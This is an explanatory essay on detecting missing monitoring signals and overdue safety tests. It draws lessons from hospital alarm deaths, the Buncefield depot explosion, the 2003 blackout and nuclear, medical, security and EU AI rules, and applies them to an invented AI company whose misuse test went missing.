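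Both vendors sell products that find such faults, and no independent study appears to have repeated either measurement. Even so, the two vendors used different methods, and both found that missing log data was a major cause of failure. Yang and colleagues compared their alerts with reports of real attacks, but only 11 attacks fell within the period of their alert logs, too few to show how often detection rules are broken. In Lemon's survey, only 57% of respondents actively assessed what their rules could detect, so a broken rule could easily go unnoticed where the others work.

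### How a lost log resembles calm

When a log source stops sending data, the rules that depend on it stop raising alerts. Unless someone has built an alert for the missing data, the security team sees only a shorter queue, which can look like a quiet day.

Counting incidents, a common way to measure SOCs, can make this worse. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 70% of respondents reported the number of incidents they handled, which has been the most common measure for ten years. Crowley points out that a rising count may mean that the SOC is improving or that threats are getting worse. A falling count is just as ambiguous, because a log source that stops sending data lowers it too. Security leaders most often named a lack of visibility across the organisation (24%) as the biggest barrier to using their SOC fully. In a comment in the same report, SANS instructor Nick Mitropoulos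 warns against taking comfort from a dashboard that shows green.

Some security operations centers (SOCs) notice when a source stops sending data. A manager interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues described asking customers, "this server has gone quiet, have you changed it?" The customers often did not know about the change until the SOC asked. An analyst was once misled when a customer's traffic disappeared on a Friday, because the customer was in a place with a different working week. Alerts for missing data therefore need to be based on what is normal for each source. The invented company has an easier task, since it knows when each test is due.

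### A health-data system that gave up on alerts

The Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University monitors up to five million public-health data points a day, including cases, hospital admissions and deaths. An unusual number may be an early sign of an outbreak or a reporting error, so the reviewers handle hazards and data faults together, much as the invented company's team does. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues built Delphi's current system, and their paper *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) explains why they stopped using alerts.

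The statistical rules raised thousands of alerts a day, and some versions raised tens of thousands. The reviewers abandoned them and inspected whatever their intuition suggested, for example after hearing something on the news. As a result, they missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in measures that the screen did not show first. They also could not tell whether an uninteresting set of alerts meant a calm day or badly set thresholds. Grouping the alerts did not help, because nobody knew in advance which grouping would be useful, and some groupings hid important data.

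The new system instead ranks data points by how far they depart from what reviewers would expect, and reviewers work down the list until the items no longer seem worth their time. In a three-month evaluation, Joshi and colleagues measured a 54-fold improvement in reviewers' speed. They had registered their evaluation plan in advance, but they were testing their own system with only a few reviewers. They also compared it with an older system whose users had gone back to searching by hand, so ranking might offer much less improvement over a small set of well-chosen alerts.

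The company could use a similar list to compare gaps with hazards, scoring each item by the expected loss from leaving it for a week. In the earlier example, a failed misuse test on the updated assistant would score about 24 units and a missing one 2.4. The missing test would still rank above many routine faults. Software that scores only the results it receives would leave missing tests off the list, so the company would have to add them. It would still need to page someone about anything that can't wait until the list is next checked.

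### When an attacker causes the gap

A lost log can be evidence of an attack as well as a loss of information, because an intruder may want to stop a computer from recording what happens next. Loose electrodes on a heart monitor don't raise the same suspicion, since nobody loosens them to hide an arrhythmia.

MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, includes "Impair Command History Logging", which means interfering with a computer's record of typed commands. Underhill reports that defences blocked this technique only 1% of the time in the 2026 Picus simulations. Some SOCs may still have detected what they failed to block, but a team can't assume that its logs will be intact after an intrusion.

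An invented example shows how much a lost log should worry a security team. Suppose that a server's log fails by accident on one day in 100, and that an intruder would switch it off half the time. If one server in 10,000 has an intruder on a given day, a lost log raises the chance of an intruder fifty-fold, from 0.01% to about 0.5%, but about 199 of every 200 lost logs would still be accidents.

A second clue can make the same gap much more urgent. If the log stopped just after a type of login that is 20 times as common with an intruder as without one, the chance of an intruder would rise to about 9%, assuming the two clues are independent. Planned maintenance at that hour would lower it. Software could check for both clues before paging anyone.

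Attackers can adapt to the way a SOC ranks its alerts. Schonberg argues that they already design attacks to blend into the low-severity backlog. He infers this from the kinds of alert Intezer sees, and the claim helps the company sell its product, but attackers do have an incentive to hide there. If a SOC always leaves lost logs in a queue for a week, an intruder who learns this can switch off a log and have a week before anyone investigates. A long record of harmless failures would not reveal this weakness, because it shows only how often logs fail by accident.

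The invented company should therefore ask who could have stopped the July misuse test and whether they had a reason to. A team facing a deadline might have cancelled it, or an intruder who had tampered with the assistant might have done so to avoid discovery. The company could record every change to the test schedule in a log that the people who run the tests can't edit. If the log showed that somebody had cancelled the run without giving a reason, that would itself suggest harm, and the operations team should treat the missing test as a hazard alert.

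## Deaths and accidents in which a signal was missing

Security teams seldom learn what their unopened alerts would have revealed, but accident investigators work backwards from the harm, so they can show how a missing signal contributed to it. Cases from hospitals, a fuel depot, a power grid and a telephone network show three kinds of failure. In some, nobody detected that a signal was missing. In others, the equipment detected it but gave it a low priority, or staff were so used to harmless alerts that they mistook an emergency for a routine fault.

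### Patients with no monitor attached

*Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) reviewed deaths that Pennsylvania hospitals reported between June 2004 and December 2010. A keyword search found 187 reports, and analysts at the state's Patient Safety Authority linked 35 of the deaths to the handling of alarms. Most involved telemetry (portable heart monitors).

| What went wrong | Deaths |
|---|---|
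| Monitoring equipment not connected | 14 |
| Patient unmonitored around a diagnostic test | 6 |
| Inadequate response to an alarm | 6 |
| Alarm silenced | 4 |
| Equipment failure | 4 |
| Unknown | 1 |

In 20 of the 35 deaths, the equipment was disconnected or the patient was away from it for a test, compared with ten in which staff silenced an alarm or responded inadequately. One patient's admission orders included telemetry, but nobody started it. When another patient came back from an X-ray, staff did not reconnect the heart monitor, and about twenty minutes later they found the patient without a pulse. In a third case, a nurse responding to a drip pump alarm found that the patient had no pulse and that the heart monitor's cable had come loose.

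These deaths support detecting gaps more than making alerts louder, because a monitor that nobody has switched on can't sound an alarm. Some of the 14 disconnected monitors may have raised a technical alarm when the electrodes came off, but the short extracts that Lacker quotes don't mention one. To find a patient whose monitoring never started, a hospital has to compare a list of patients who need monitoring with the monitors in use. The invented company needs its list of required tests for the same reason.

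The six deaths around diagnostic tests followed planned interruptions. Staff had a good reason to take the patient off the monitor, and the danger came from the gap before monitoring resumed, which was only about 12 minutes in one case. If the company pauses its misuse test during maintenance, it should therefore set an end time for the pause and raise an alert if the test has not resumed by then.

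In one of the equipment failures, software made the gap worse. To save battery power, a manufacturer's default setting switched telemetry units off after ten minutes without a usable signal, and staff then had to remove and replace the battery to restart accurate monitoring. A test program that stopped trying after several crashes would similarly turn a temporary fault into a permanent gap.

### A fuel gauge that stopped moving

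Gaps are harder to notice when a screen keeps showing an old value. This happened in December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot north-west of London, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators).

Petrol was flowing into Tank 912 when its gauge stuck at 03:05. The level kept rising, but the control room's screen still showed the 03:05 reading. The gauge system's three high-level alarms all relied on that reading, so none sounded. A separate switch should have stopped the delivery and sounded a final alarm, but it did not work because the contractor's staff had left off the padlock needed to hold its test lever in position. They apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering.

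The petrol tank at Buncefield overflowed at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour exploded just after 06:01, injuring over 40 people but killing nobody, and the fire burned for five days. Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

The stuck reading was out of date but looked current. The company would create the same problem if its July dashboard displayed June's count of four without a date. The three alarms also offered less protection than three independent alarms would have, because one fault disabled them all. If the company had several alert rules that read the same misuse count, a missing count would disable them all too.

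Software could have detected the stuck gauge by comparing its reading with what should have been happening in the tank. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when a reading was unexpectedly static. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the depot already had a simpler function that compared a tank's intended and actual movement, but staff had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912. An alarm soon after 03:05 would have given staff more than two hours to stop the delivery.

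Such an alarm would have been hard to interpret. The supervisors could not see whether the pipeline was running or how fast, and a tank's level could stay the same with nothing wrong if road tankers were emptying it as it filled.

The depot's gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, but nobody properly identified the cause. Staff did not use the defect log consistently, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed.

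Staff had also used tanks without a working backup switch. In 2004 they used Tank 912 for nearly three months after learning that its previous switch was broken, and another busy petrol tank ran for at least nine months without a working switch. The Competent Authority criticises managers for failing to consider the unreliable gauge and the faulty switch together. Either fault might have been tolerable if the other safeguard had worked. Similarly, the AI company should give a missing misuse test higher priority if its system for detecting misuse in live conversations is also not working.

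### A control room without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. The control system still collected valid measurements, but the operators relied on alarms to identify the important ones. They did not know the alarms had stopped, and FirstEnergy had not set up an alarm for that failure, so they took the silence as a sign that the grid was in good condition. Psychologists have studied this kind of reliance in the laboratory.

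Other software did page FirstEnergy's IT staff when some remote terminals failed from about 14:20, when the main alarm server failed at 14:41, and when the backup server failed at 14:54. The IT staff did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff finished restarting the main server, saw that all the expected programs were running and believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm software was still frozen, but they did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. An operator first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42. By then, three major power lines had failed after touching overgrown trees.

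The high-priority alerts did not help, even though people responded to them, because they reported failed computers and went to staff who were not responsible for running the grid. NERC, the electricity industry's reliability body, told FirstEnergy to write a procedure that covered testing and notifying operators when a critical function is lost (*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, 2004). The AI company could apply both parts to its misuse test. A gap alert should reach whoever can restrict the assistant, as well as the engineer who can repair the test. After a repair, the engineer could also send an invented count of sixty through the system to check that it raises an alert.

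The missing alarms also led operators to reject correct information. At 14:32, staff at AEP, a neighbouring electricity company, called to report that a line between the two companies had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. Several chart recorders in the control room were drawing flat lines because they kept repeating the last valid measurement, but the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

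The operators had also lost much of their independent backup. The Midwest ISO, the regional grid coordinator, had software that normally assessed the grid's condition every five minutes. An analyst turned off the automatic runs to investigate an error, fixed it and went to lunch, forgetting to turn them back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but another data problem kept the software from working fully until 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade across the region. The analyst's shutdown was a planned interruption with no set end time, much like the gaps in monitoring around hospital tests.

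Late detection also made the repair riskier. Once the IT staff knew about the alarms, they discussed a complete restart with the operators. The operators rejected it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer working tools during the restart. A restart at 14:15, before any of the three lines had failed, would have been much safer.

The missing alarms were only one cause of the blackout. The Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid and its failure to trim trees. The alarm software had also failed before, apparently without a comparable blackout.

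### Detached electrodes with quiet alarms

In a series of patient deaths in Massachusetts, heart monitors often detected the missing signal. The Boston Globe's *State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts* (2011) used public records to find at least 11 deaths since 2005 in which hospital staff had responded inadequately, or not at all, to heart monitor alarms. At least three deaths involved alarms for a detached electrode, and another three involved alarms for a low battery or other malfunction.

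Doctors admitted one patient, an elderly man, after a fainting fit and a seizure because they feared he might have a heart attack. The cables of his heart monitor slipped off his chest, and the monitor sounded its alarm for detached electrodes. Someone silenced the alarm without reattaching the electrodes, and staff either did not hear or ignored the later beeps. Nearly three hours after the cables came off, a nurse found him without a pulse. The crisis alarm had not sounded because the monitor was no longer receiving a signal from his heart.

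At another hospital, a low-battery alarm sounded for about 75 minutes before the battery died. The patient's heart then failed, again without a crisis alarm. Of the 11 deaths the Globe described, eight involved a loose connection, a flat battery or another fault in the monitoring. In two others, staff did not respond to alarms about the patient's condition. In the last, nurses mixed up two patients' monitors and gave one patient the wrong treatment.

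Quiet technical alarms probably contributed to some of these deaths. One monitor gave a low-pitched beep that nurses said they had not heard. Another sounded softly, and at a third hospital someone had turned the volume down. These alarms had a low priority even though each meant that the most important alarm might no longer work. The foghorn rule at UCSF was better in this respect because it based a gap alert's priority on the hazard alerts that the gap disabled.

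Even a high-priority alarm may still go unanswered. In one of the two deaths that involved unanswered alarms about the patient's condition, a man's heart slowed and stopped over about 20 minutes. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps or seeing the warnings on three hallway signs. Making technical alarms louder would add to the noise in which nurses already miss alarms.

The hospitals made alarms for detached electrodes more piercing, but they also bought electrodes that stay on better and began checking batteries every morning. The Globe does not report whether any of these changes reduced deaths.

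Massachusetts and Pennsylvania may have differed less than these records suggest. The Globe looked for deaths in which staff had failed to respond to alarms, so it would probably have missed a patient who was never connected to a monitor. The two sets of records therefore can't show whether missing alarms or ignored alarms are more common.

### When an emergency looks like another loose electrode

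A high priority would have been less useful where staff had learned to expect faults to be harmless. *A death resulting from failure to rescue*, a teaching case from the Joint Commission, a US organisation that accredits hospitals, combines material from more than one incident, so it is evidence of how such a death can happen rather than a record of a particular death.

In the case, a patient recovering from surgery has electrodes that keep coming loose. The next morning, the monitor shows an abnormal rhythm that seems to mean they are off again. The technician calls the nurse, who doesn't answer. The patient's heart then develops a dangerously fast rhythm, but the technician is busy with another patient and forgets to make the second call that hospital policy requires after five minutes. Two technicians normally watch about 120 patients, but the other technician is away collecting a used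 monitor. After 27 minutes, the nurse finds the patient unresponsive on a routine round. Missing equipment and confusion over the defibrillator delay the resuscitation, and the patient dies.

The Joint Commission attributes the technician's mistake to alarm fatigue from the frequent disconnections. A louder alarm for detached electrodes would not have removed the cause of that fatigue, since most of the earlier alarms were presumably about electrodes. In the case, the hospital adds a third technician, decides whom to call when a nurse does not answer, and has staff check the electrodes at every shift change.

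The company could make the same mistake if its misuse test crashed every month because of a request limit. By July, the people on duty would probably blame the limit again, even if somebody had cancelled the test. Fixing the crash would make the next missing result easier to take seriously. Until then, the alert could show whether the latest crash has the same error message as the earlier ones.

Planned work can also give staff an innocent explanation for a real failure. In September 2025, engineers working on a firewall at Optus, an Australian telephone company, accidentally blocked emergency calls in several states. James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect and that the 14-hour outage was linked to two deaths.

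Alerts began within minutes, according to an account of the independent review that TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, republished. Optus's contractor, Nokia, dismissed the first alert as part of the planned work. After a second alert, Optus asked whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated. The software counted emergency calls as a national total, which hid failures in individual states. Five customers reported that they could not reach the emergency service, but call-centre staff followed a script and did not pass the reports on.

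Telstra, the company that receives Australia's emergency calls, found no evidence of missed calls in its own systems and learned of the outage from an Optus media conference, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The blocked calls had never reached Telstra, so its systems had no record of them.

### Which failures a louder alert could prevent

The three failures need different remedies, and a higher priority is the main remedy for only one of them.

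| Failure | Main examples | Likely effect of a louder alert | More useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody detected the gap | Unmonitored patients in Pennsylvania, the Buncefield gauge, FirstEnergy's alarms | None, because the gap raised no alert | Compare the signals received with those expected |
| The equipment detected the gap but ranked it too low | Detached electrodes and low batteries in Massachusetts | A faster response, at least while such alerts are rare | Base the priority on the hazard alert that no longer works |
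| Staff mistook an emergency for a routine fault | The Joint Commission's case, the first alerts at Optus | Small, and possibly harmful if it adds noise | Repair recurring faults and check each one for a different cause |

Some cases belong in more than one row. On the night of the Buncefield explosion, nobody detected that the gauge had stuck, but staff had known for months that it was unreliable and had not treated this as urgent. At Optus, call monitoring also did not reveal the gap in individual states.

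Most of these gaps became deadly or destructive within minutes or hours, so a ticket for the next working day would have come too late. Not every missing safety evaluation needs a page, though. The patients were on monitors because they were already at risk, and petrol was flowing into Tank 912 when its gauge stuck. The closest equivalent for the company is a gap that opens just as a new model reaches the public. A missing test on a model that nobody is using yet can wait, provided that a gate blocks its release.

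### The gaps that nobody reports

Collections of fatal cases make monitoring gaps look more dangerous than they usually are. An earlier Pennsylvania review, *Alarm Interventions during Medical Telemetry Monitoring* (2008), covered 277 reports from June 2004 to October 2006 in which staff had not monitored patients consistently. Three of the patients died, or about 1%. That rate is probably too high for gaps in general, because staff are unlikely to report every electrode they reattach, and the UCSF monitors sounded thousands of technical alarms in a single month.

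Buncefield shows how experience can mislead in either direction. Someone who knew only about the explosion would think a stuck gauge was extremely dangerous, while a supervisor who had freed the same gauge many times would have good reason to think it was a nuisance. Neither would know what share of stuck gauges end in an overflow, which the company would need to know to set a threshold for paging someone.

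Lacker also cautions that nobody can know whether timely alarms would have saved the patients who were off their monitors for tests. Staff might have responded too late, or the patients might have been too ill to survive. Hospitals listed 102 possible contributing factors for the 35 deaths, including poor communication, distractions and procedures that staff had not followed. Restoring the missing signal would not have fixed many of these problems.

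Case reports can also leave out gaps that did cause harm. If a patient dies while disconnected from a monitor and staff reconnect it without recording the fault, the death may look like an ordinary heart attack. The company could miss a dangerous gap in the same way if it skipped July's misuse test and ran the next one in August, after another update. A good result then would not show whether July's model had been safe. To find out, the company would have to test a saved copy of that model.

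## Written rules for overdue tests and lost signals

Nuclear regulators, medical engineers and security specialists have all written rules for how long a machine can keep running after a test falls overdue or a signal disappears. These rules reflect experience with many harmless gaps and a few harmful ones, and perhaps compromises with the companies that have to follow them. They aren't evidence that the chosen limits work.

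### A missed test at a nuclear power plant

A nuclear power plant's standby safety systems do nothing until an accident, so a standby pump could be broken for months without anyone noticing. US plants therefore have to test such equipment at set intervals, such as weekly or monthly. A plant's licence also contains "limiting conditions for operation", which list what must be working while the reactor runs. If the plant does not meet a condition, staff must take specified actions, which can include shutting the reactor down.

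NRC's *Surveillance Requirement (SR) Applicability*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule as adopted at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, deals with a late test in stages:

1. Staff have 1.25 times the interval, starting from the previous test. A test with a 30-day interval is therefore on time for 37.5 days.
2. After that, the plant has failed the requirement, just as if the equipment had failed its test, unless staff use a delay period.
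3. The delay period starts when someone discovers the missed test. It lasts for 24 hours or one full test interval, whichever is longer.
4. If the delay exceeds 24 hours, the plant must evaluate the added risk and manage it.
5. If staff have not done the test when the delay ends, or if the equipment fails the test, they must immediately declare the condition unmet and take the specified actions.

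Under this rule, the invented company's misuse test would not be late on 2 July, because the last test ran on 1 June and the grace period would continue until 8 July. If the team discovered the gap on 8 July, the delay period could last until 7 August. By then the assistant would have gone 67 days without a test and, under the earlier ageing calculation, the chance of danger would be more than twice the threshold for a page.

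The 24 June update makes the company's position worse. Some nuclear tests fall due after a specified event instead of at regular intervals, and the 25% grace period does not apply to a test that staff have to do only once. A misuse test after an update is more like one of these than like a regular test. The company would then have to test the new model, with no grace period, as well as run its regular July test.

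The delay period also starts when the plant discovers the missed test, however long ago the test was due. A plant that overlooked a monthly test for half a year would still have up to a month to do it. The rule therefore depends on plants reliably noticing missed tests.

### Why the regulator allowed more time

Before 1987, a nuclear plant that accidentally exceeded a test interval could have to shut down unnecessarily. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed this in a letter quoted in Federal Register (2001), a notice in the US government's official journal. The NRC called it "overly conservative" to assume that equipment is broken because nobody has tested it, since the vast majority of tests find the equipment working. It therefore gave plants 24 hours to do a missed test, or one test interval if that was shorter.

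The NRC chose 24 hours by engineering judgement because it had no suitable tools for setting a delay case by case. It also recognised that some tests would take longer to arrange and that plants would have to ask for an exemption.

In 1999, a nuclear industry task force proposed giving plants the longer of the two periods instead of the shorter. The NRC approved this in October 2001, according to its *Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant, Unit Nos. 1 and 2* (2002), which applied the change to a plant in Maryland. The table shows the longest permitted time between tests under each version, assuming staff discover the missed test as soon as the grace period ends.

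| Test interval | Longest gap under the 1987 rule | Longest gap under the 2001 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 27 hours | 39 hours |
| 7 days | 9.75 days | 15.75 days |
| 30 days | 38.5 days | 67.5 days |
| 365 days | 457 days | 821 days |

The change affected infrequent tests most. It was meant to let staff choose a suitable time for a missed test, because doing one under the wrong plant conditions can add risk. The NRC also justified the change on the grounds that plants miss only a very small fraction of their tests, that the delay covers only tests missed unintentionally, and that every missed test goes into a programme for correcting the plant's faults.

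The NRC also limited how plants could use the extra time. Its staff changed the industry's wording so that plants would have to manage the added risk as well as evaluate it. Under the accompanying guidance, plant staff should do the test at the "first reasonable opportunity" and should not use the delay as a convenient way to test less often. For important equipment, they should calculate the added risk and, if it is significant, use the result to choose the safest course of action. The delay does not apply to equipment that staff already know is broken.

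The rule therefore sets a distant final deadline but requires an early decision. If the company copied it, a missing misuse test would not trigger a page, but within 24 hours somebody would have to run the test or write down why waiting was acceptable. To delay the July test, that person would have to explain why June's result still applied after the 24 June update.

### Whether the nuclear reason applies to AI models

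The NRC's 1987 reason relies on faults being rare. If equipment is rarely broken, a late test rarely leaves a fault undetected. To use the same argument, an AI company would need to know that its own tests rarely find a problem. The phrase "the vast majority" is too vague to copy, because pass rates of 90% and 99.99% would both fit it but would justify very different delays.

Past test results are also a better guide to the next result for a nuclear plant than for the company's assistant. A pump that passed last month is still the same pump, apart from wear and repairs, but the assistant had a different model after 24 June from the one that passed its earlier tests.

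The nuclear delay covers only tests missed unintentionally, so it is reasonable to assume that they would mostly have turned out like tests done on time. That assumption fails if somebody withheld a bad result or cancelled a test to meet a deadline. An AI company that adopted the delay would therefore need to find out why a test was missing before relying on its usual pass rate.

The two cases also differ in how soon a fault is likely to do harm. A broken standby pump does harm only if an accident happens before anyone repairs it. If, to use invented figures, an untested pump has a 1% chance of being broken and there is a one in 1,000 chance of needing it during the delay, the chance of both is one in 100,000. A public assistant receives misuse requests every day, so a 1% chance that its safeguards are broken is close to a 1% chance that they are already failing to stop misuse. A reactor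 accident could do far more harm than most misuse of an assistant, but the company has less reason than a reactor operator to expect that a fault will stay harmless until the next test.

Running the test is usually easier for the company too. Nuclear staff may have to wait until the reactor is in a suitable state, while the company can rerun 500 requests on a copy of the model without disturbing its users. A month's delay makes little sense for a test that takes an hour, though it would be more reasonable for an evaluation that needs outside experts or several weeks of work.

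The NRC's reason is therefore a fair objection to treating every missing evaluation as a failed one. It is a weaker reason for leaving the test undone, and the NRC still expected staff to test at the first reasonable opportunity.

### How a medical standard ranks alarms

The nuclear rule ties its final deadline mainly to how often a test is due. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, instead bases urgency on how quickly a patient could come to harm. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2* explains that a manufacturer, or the people who write the standard for a particular device, should assign each alarm a priority after analysing the risk. They should consider mainly how severe the harm would be if nobody corrected the problem and how soon it would begin, but also how well the alarm distinguishes real problems from false ones.

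| Category | When harm is likely if nobody responds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Within seconds to several minutes | A stopped heart, failure of a device that supports the heart |
| Prompt | After at least several to many minutes | Many abnormal heart rhythms, high or low blood pressure |
| Delayed | After many minutes to hours | Failure of a feeding pump or of a pump that supplies routine fluids |

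Equipment failures appear in both the highest and the lowest category. A failed heart-support device is an emergency, while a failed feeding pump can wait a little. The priority depends on what the patient loses, not on whether the alarm concerns the patient or the machine. By the same logic, a gap alert should not automatically rank below every hazard alert.

An alarm's category can also change with circumstances. A pause in breathing normally falls in the "prompt" category, but a prolonged pause, or one with an extreme lack of oxygen, is more urgent. A missing misuse test likewise becomes more urgent the longer it is missing.

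Manufacturers should generally choose the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows. They should reserve high-priority alarms for the few problems that need a response within seconds to a couple of minutes, and many types of equipment need no high-priority alarms. This advice is consistent with the hospital studies in which nurses responded more slowly after many non-actionable alarms. The priority is only a suggestion, and the person who hears the alarm decides how quickly to act.

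By these definitions, the gap alert on 2 July would be in the lowest category. If the update had weakened the safeguards, a user could obtain working malware within minutes, but most of the harm in the earlier example built up over a week, so a ticket due the next day would be soon enough. The three alerts about malicious code should come first because the harm in those cases may already have begun.

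A different model could justify a stronger response. Suppose the missing test was meant to show whether the assistant gives useful help with biological weapons. A user might need months to act on the assistant's answer, which makes the harm slow by medical standards. But the company could not take the answer back, so its last chance to prevent the harm might come in the first few minutes. The company should therefore rank alerts by how long it has left to prevent the harm, rather than by when the injury would occur.

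According to the standard's rationale, some treatment machines can injure a patient before even a well-designed alarm could bring help, and automatic protection in such machines is "highly desirable, if not essential". The equivalent for an AI company is a gate that automatically holds a model back when a required safety evaluation is missing or outdated.

### When a security log stops

Security rules allow less time for noticing a gap. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces a rule of that name from the US standards body NIST's catalogue of security controls. If a system's logging fails, for example because of a software error or a full disk, the system must alert named people or roles within a period the organisation has set. The organisation must also decide whether to shut the system down, stop recording, overwrite the oldest records or do nothing beyond sending the alert.

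NIST sorts systems by how much harm a security failure could do, and its basic logging rule applies at all three levels (low, moderate and high). At the high level, NIST adds a warning before log storage fills up and real-time alerts for the failures the organisation considers most serious. The organisation decides how fast "real-time" has to be.

AU-5 also has stronger options that NIST does not require at any level. One shuts down all or part of the system, or puts it into a limited mode, if logging fails and no other logging system can take over. Another provides a backup logging system. So even for the most sensitive systems, NIST's default is to alert a person quickly and let the organisation decide whether to stop the system.

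AU-5 leaves the time limit blank for each organisation to fill in. This is useful because someone has to choose the limit before a failure happens, when nobody is tired or under pressure to keep the system running. But an organisation that wrote "30 days" would follow the wording while defeating its purpose. AU-5 therefore doesn't specify whether an hour or a day is right for an AI company with a missing result.

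Companies that handle payment cards follow the PCI DSS standard. WithPCI's *Failures of critical security control systems are detected, alerted, and addressed promptly* reproduces requirement 10.7.2, which has been mandatory since 31 March 2025. The requirement covers ten kinds of security control, including firewalls, logs, the systems that review those logs, and automated security testing tools. If one fails, the company must detect the failure, raise an alert and deal with it promptly. Assessors check this by reading the company's documents, watching its alert process and interviewing its staff.

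This requirement closely matches the invented company's situation because it covers testing tools. A broken misuse test is itself a failed control, so a rule like 10.7.2 would require an alert even if no harmful conversation had come to light. The requirement does not define "promptly" in hours. Its stated purpose is to stop failures from going unnoticed for long periods while attackers break into systems and steal card data.

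One good reason for security rules to be stricter than nuclear ones is that an intruder, unlike a worn valve, can cause a gap on purpose. Another is that events missing from a log usually cannot be recovered later, whereas plant staff can test a pump late and still learn whether it works.

An outage in conversation recording should usually have a shorter deadline than an overdue test. If July's misuse test did not run, the team can test a saved copy of the model later. But if the system that records conversations stopped, the team may never learn what users obtained during that time.

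### Settings for missing data and heartbeat alerts

A written rule has an effect only if somebody builds it into the monitoring system. Grafana's four settings for missing data, described earlier, roughly match the choices these other fields have made.

| Setting for missing data | Effect on July's misuse test | Closest written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a separate alert | The team learns that there is no count | AU-5 and PCI DSS 10.7.2 |
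| Treat the limit as crossed | The missing count has the same effect as a failure | The nuclear rule once the delay period has ended |
| Keep the previous state | June's pass carries over into July | The nuclear rule during the grace and delay periods |
| Treat the data as normal | The missing count has the same effect as a pass | None of these |

Under the nuclear rule, the previous pass counts at first, then someone has to evaluate the risk, and finally the missing test counts as a failure. A company that set its software to keep the previous state would have only the first of these steps. It would need a second rule for when the old pass stops counting, or June's pass could carry over from month to month.

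With a heartbeat alert, one program sends a regular signal to show that it has done its job, and a separate timer raises an alert if the signal does not arrive in time.

The misuse test should send its heartbeat only after the count has reached the place where the operations team reads it. If it sends the heartbeat when it starts, a crash halfway through will go unnoticed. The heartbeat should include the model's version, because otherwise an on-time test of the old model would look like a success. The timer that checks for the heartbeat should run on separate equipment, so that one fault cannot stop both the test and the alert.

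In the 2003 blackout, a heartbeat signal that confirmed only that FirstEnergy's programs were running would have reassured the IT staff while the alarm software was frozen. A dummy alarm sent to the control room every few minutes would have stopped arriving when the software froze, and its absence could have triggered an alert.

The company also has to choose how long the timer waits. The 25% grace period in the nuclear rules would give a monthly test about an extra week, while the Prometheus guidance on scheduled jobs would allow enough time for two full runs. Both allowances suit jobs that often succeed on a second attempt. If software can rerun the test within an hour, a timer of a few hours would allow several attempts and still alert someone the same day.

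### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

In the European Union, the main text on repeating AI evaluations is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. It covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones, and its lead drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

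A company that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including its evaluation results and the reasons for considering its risks acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's abilities, behaviour or tools, for instance through further training
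- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier evaluations were inaccurate, or much better methods of testing.

The company must also have listed in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. If one occurs, the report needs an update.

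These triggers cover stale results much better than missing ones. The examples don't include a monthly test that crashes while the model stays the same, and the crash alone does not suggest that the earlier assessment was wrong. The Code also requires lighter tests at "trigger points", which each company defines by time, computing power, stage of development or other measures. If the company skips one of these tests, it has to record the lapse in a later review of its own safety framework, but that review may be up to 12 months away.

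The Code sets two deadlines for an update. If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the full risk assessment and the report before it makes the change available. This rule does not involve an alert. In every other case, the company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the reason for the update.

Suppose the invented company had signed the Code. If the 24 June update materially changed how its assistant handled misuse requests, the company should have completed the full assessment before that date. If the change was minor, the Code would not require one. But the company may need a test to find out whether a change is material, so if the light test is missing, the need for a full assessment could go unnoticed.

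A company must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The first exemption again depends on knowing that nothing has changed.

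The AI Office may accept a company's report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith and the company immediately sends an interim version that includes its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. This is similar to the nuclear requirement to evaluate the risk of a long delay, except that the EU extension postpones only the report, not the assessment behind it.

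### The intervals that developers set for themselves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The version that took effect on 8 July was still the latest listed on Anthropic's website on 2 December. Each report covers the company's publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The information in a report could therefore be about seven months old by the time the next one appears.

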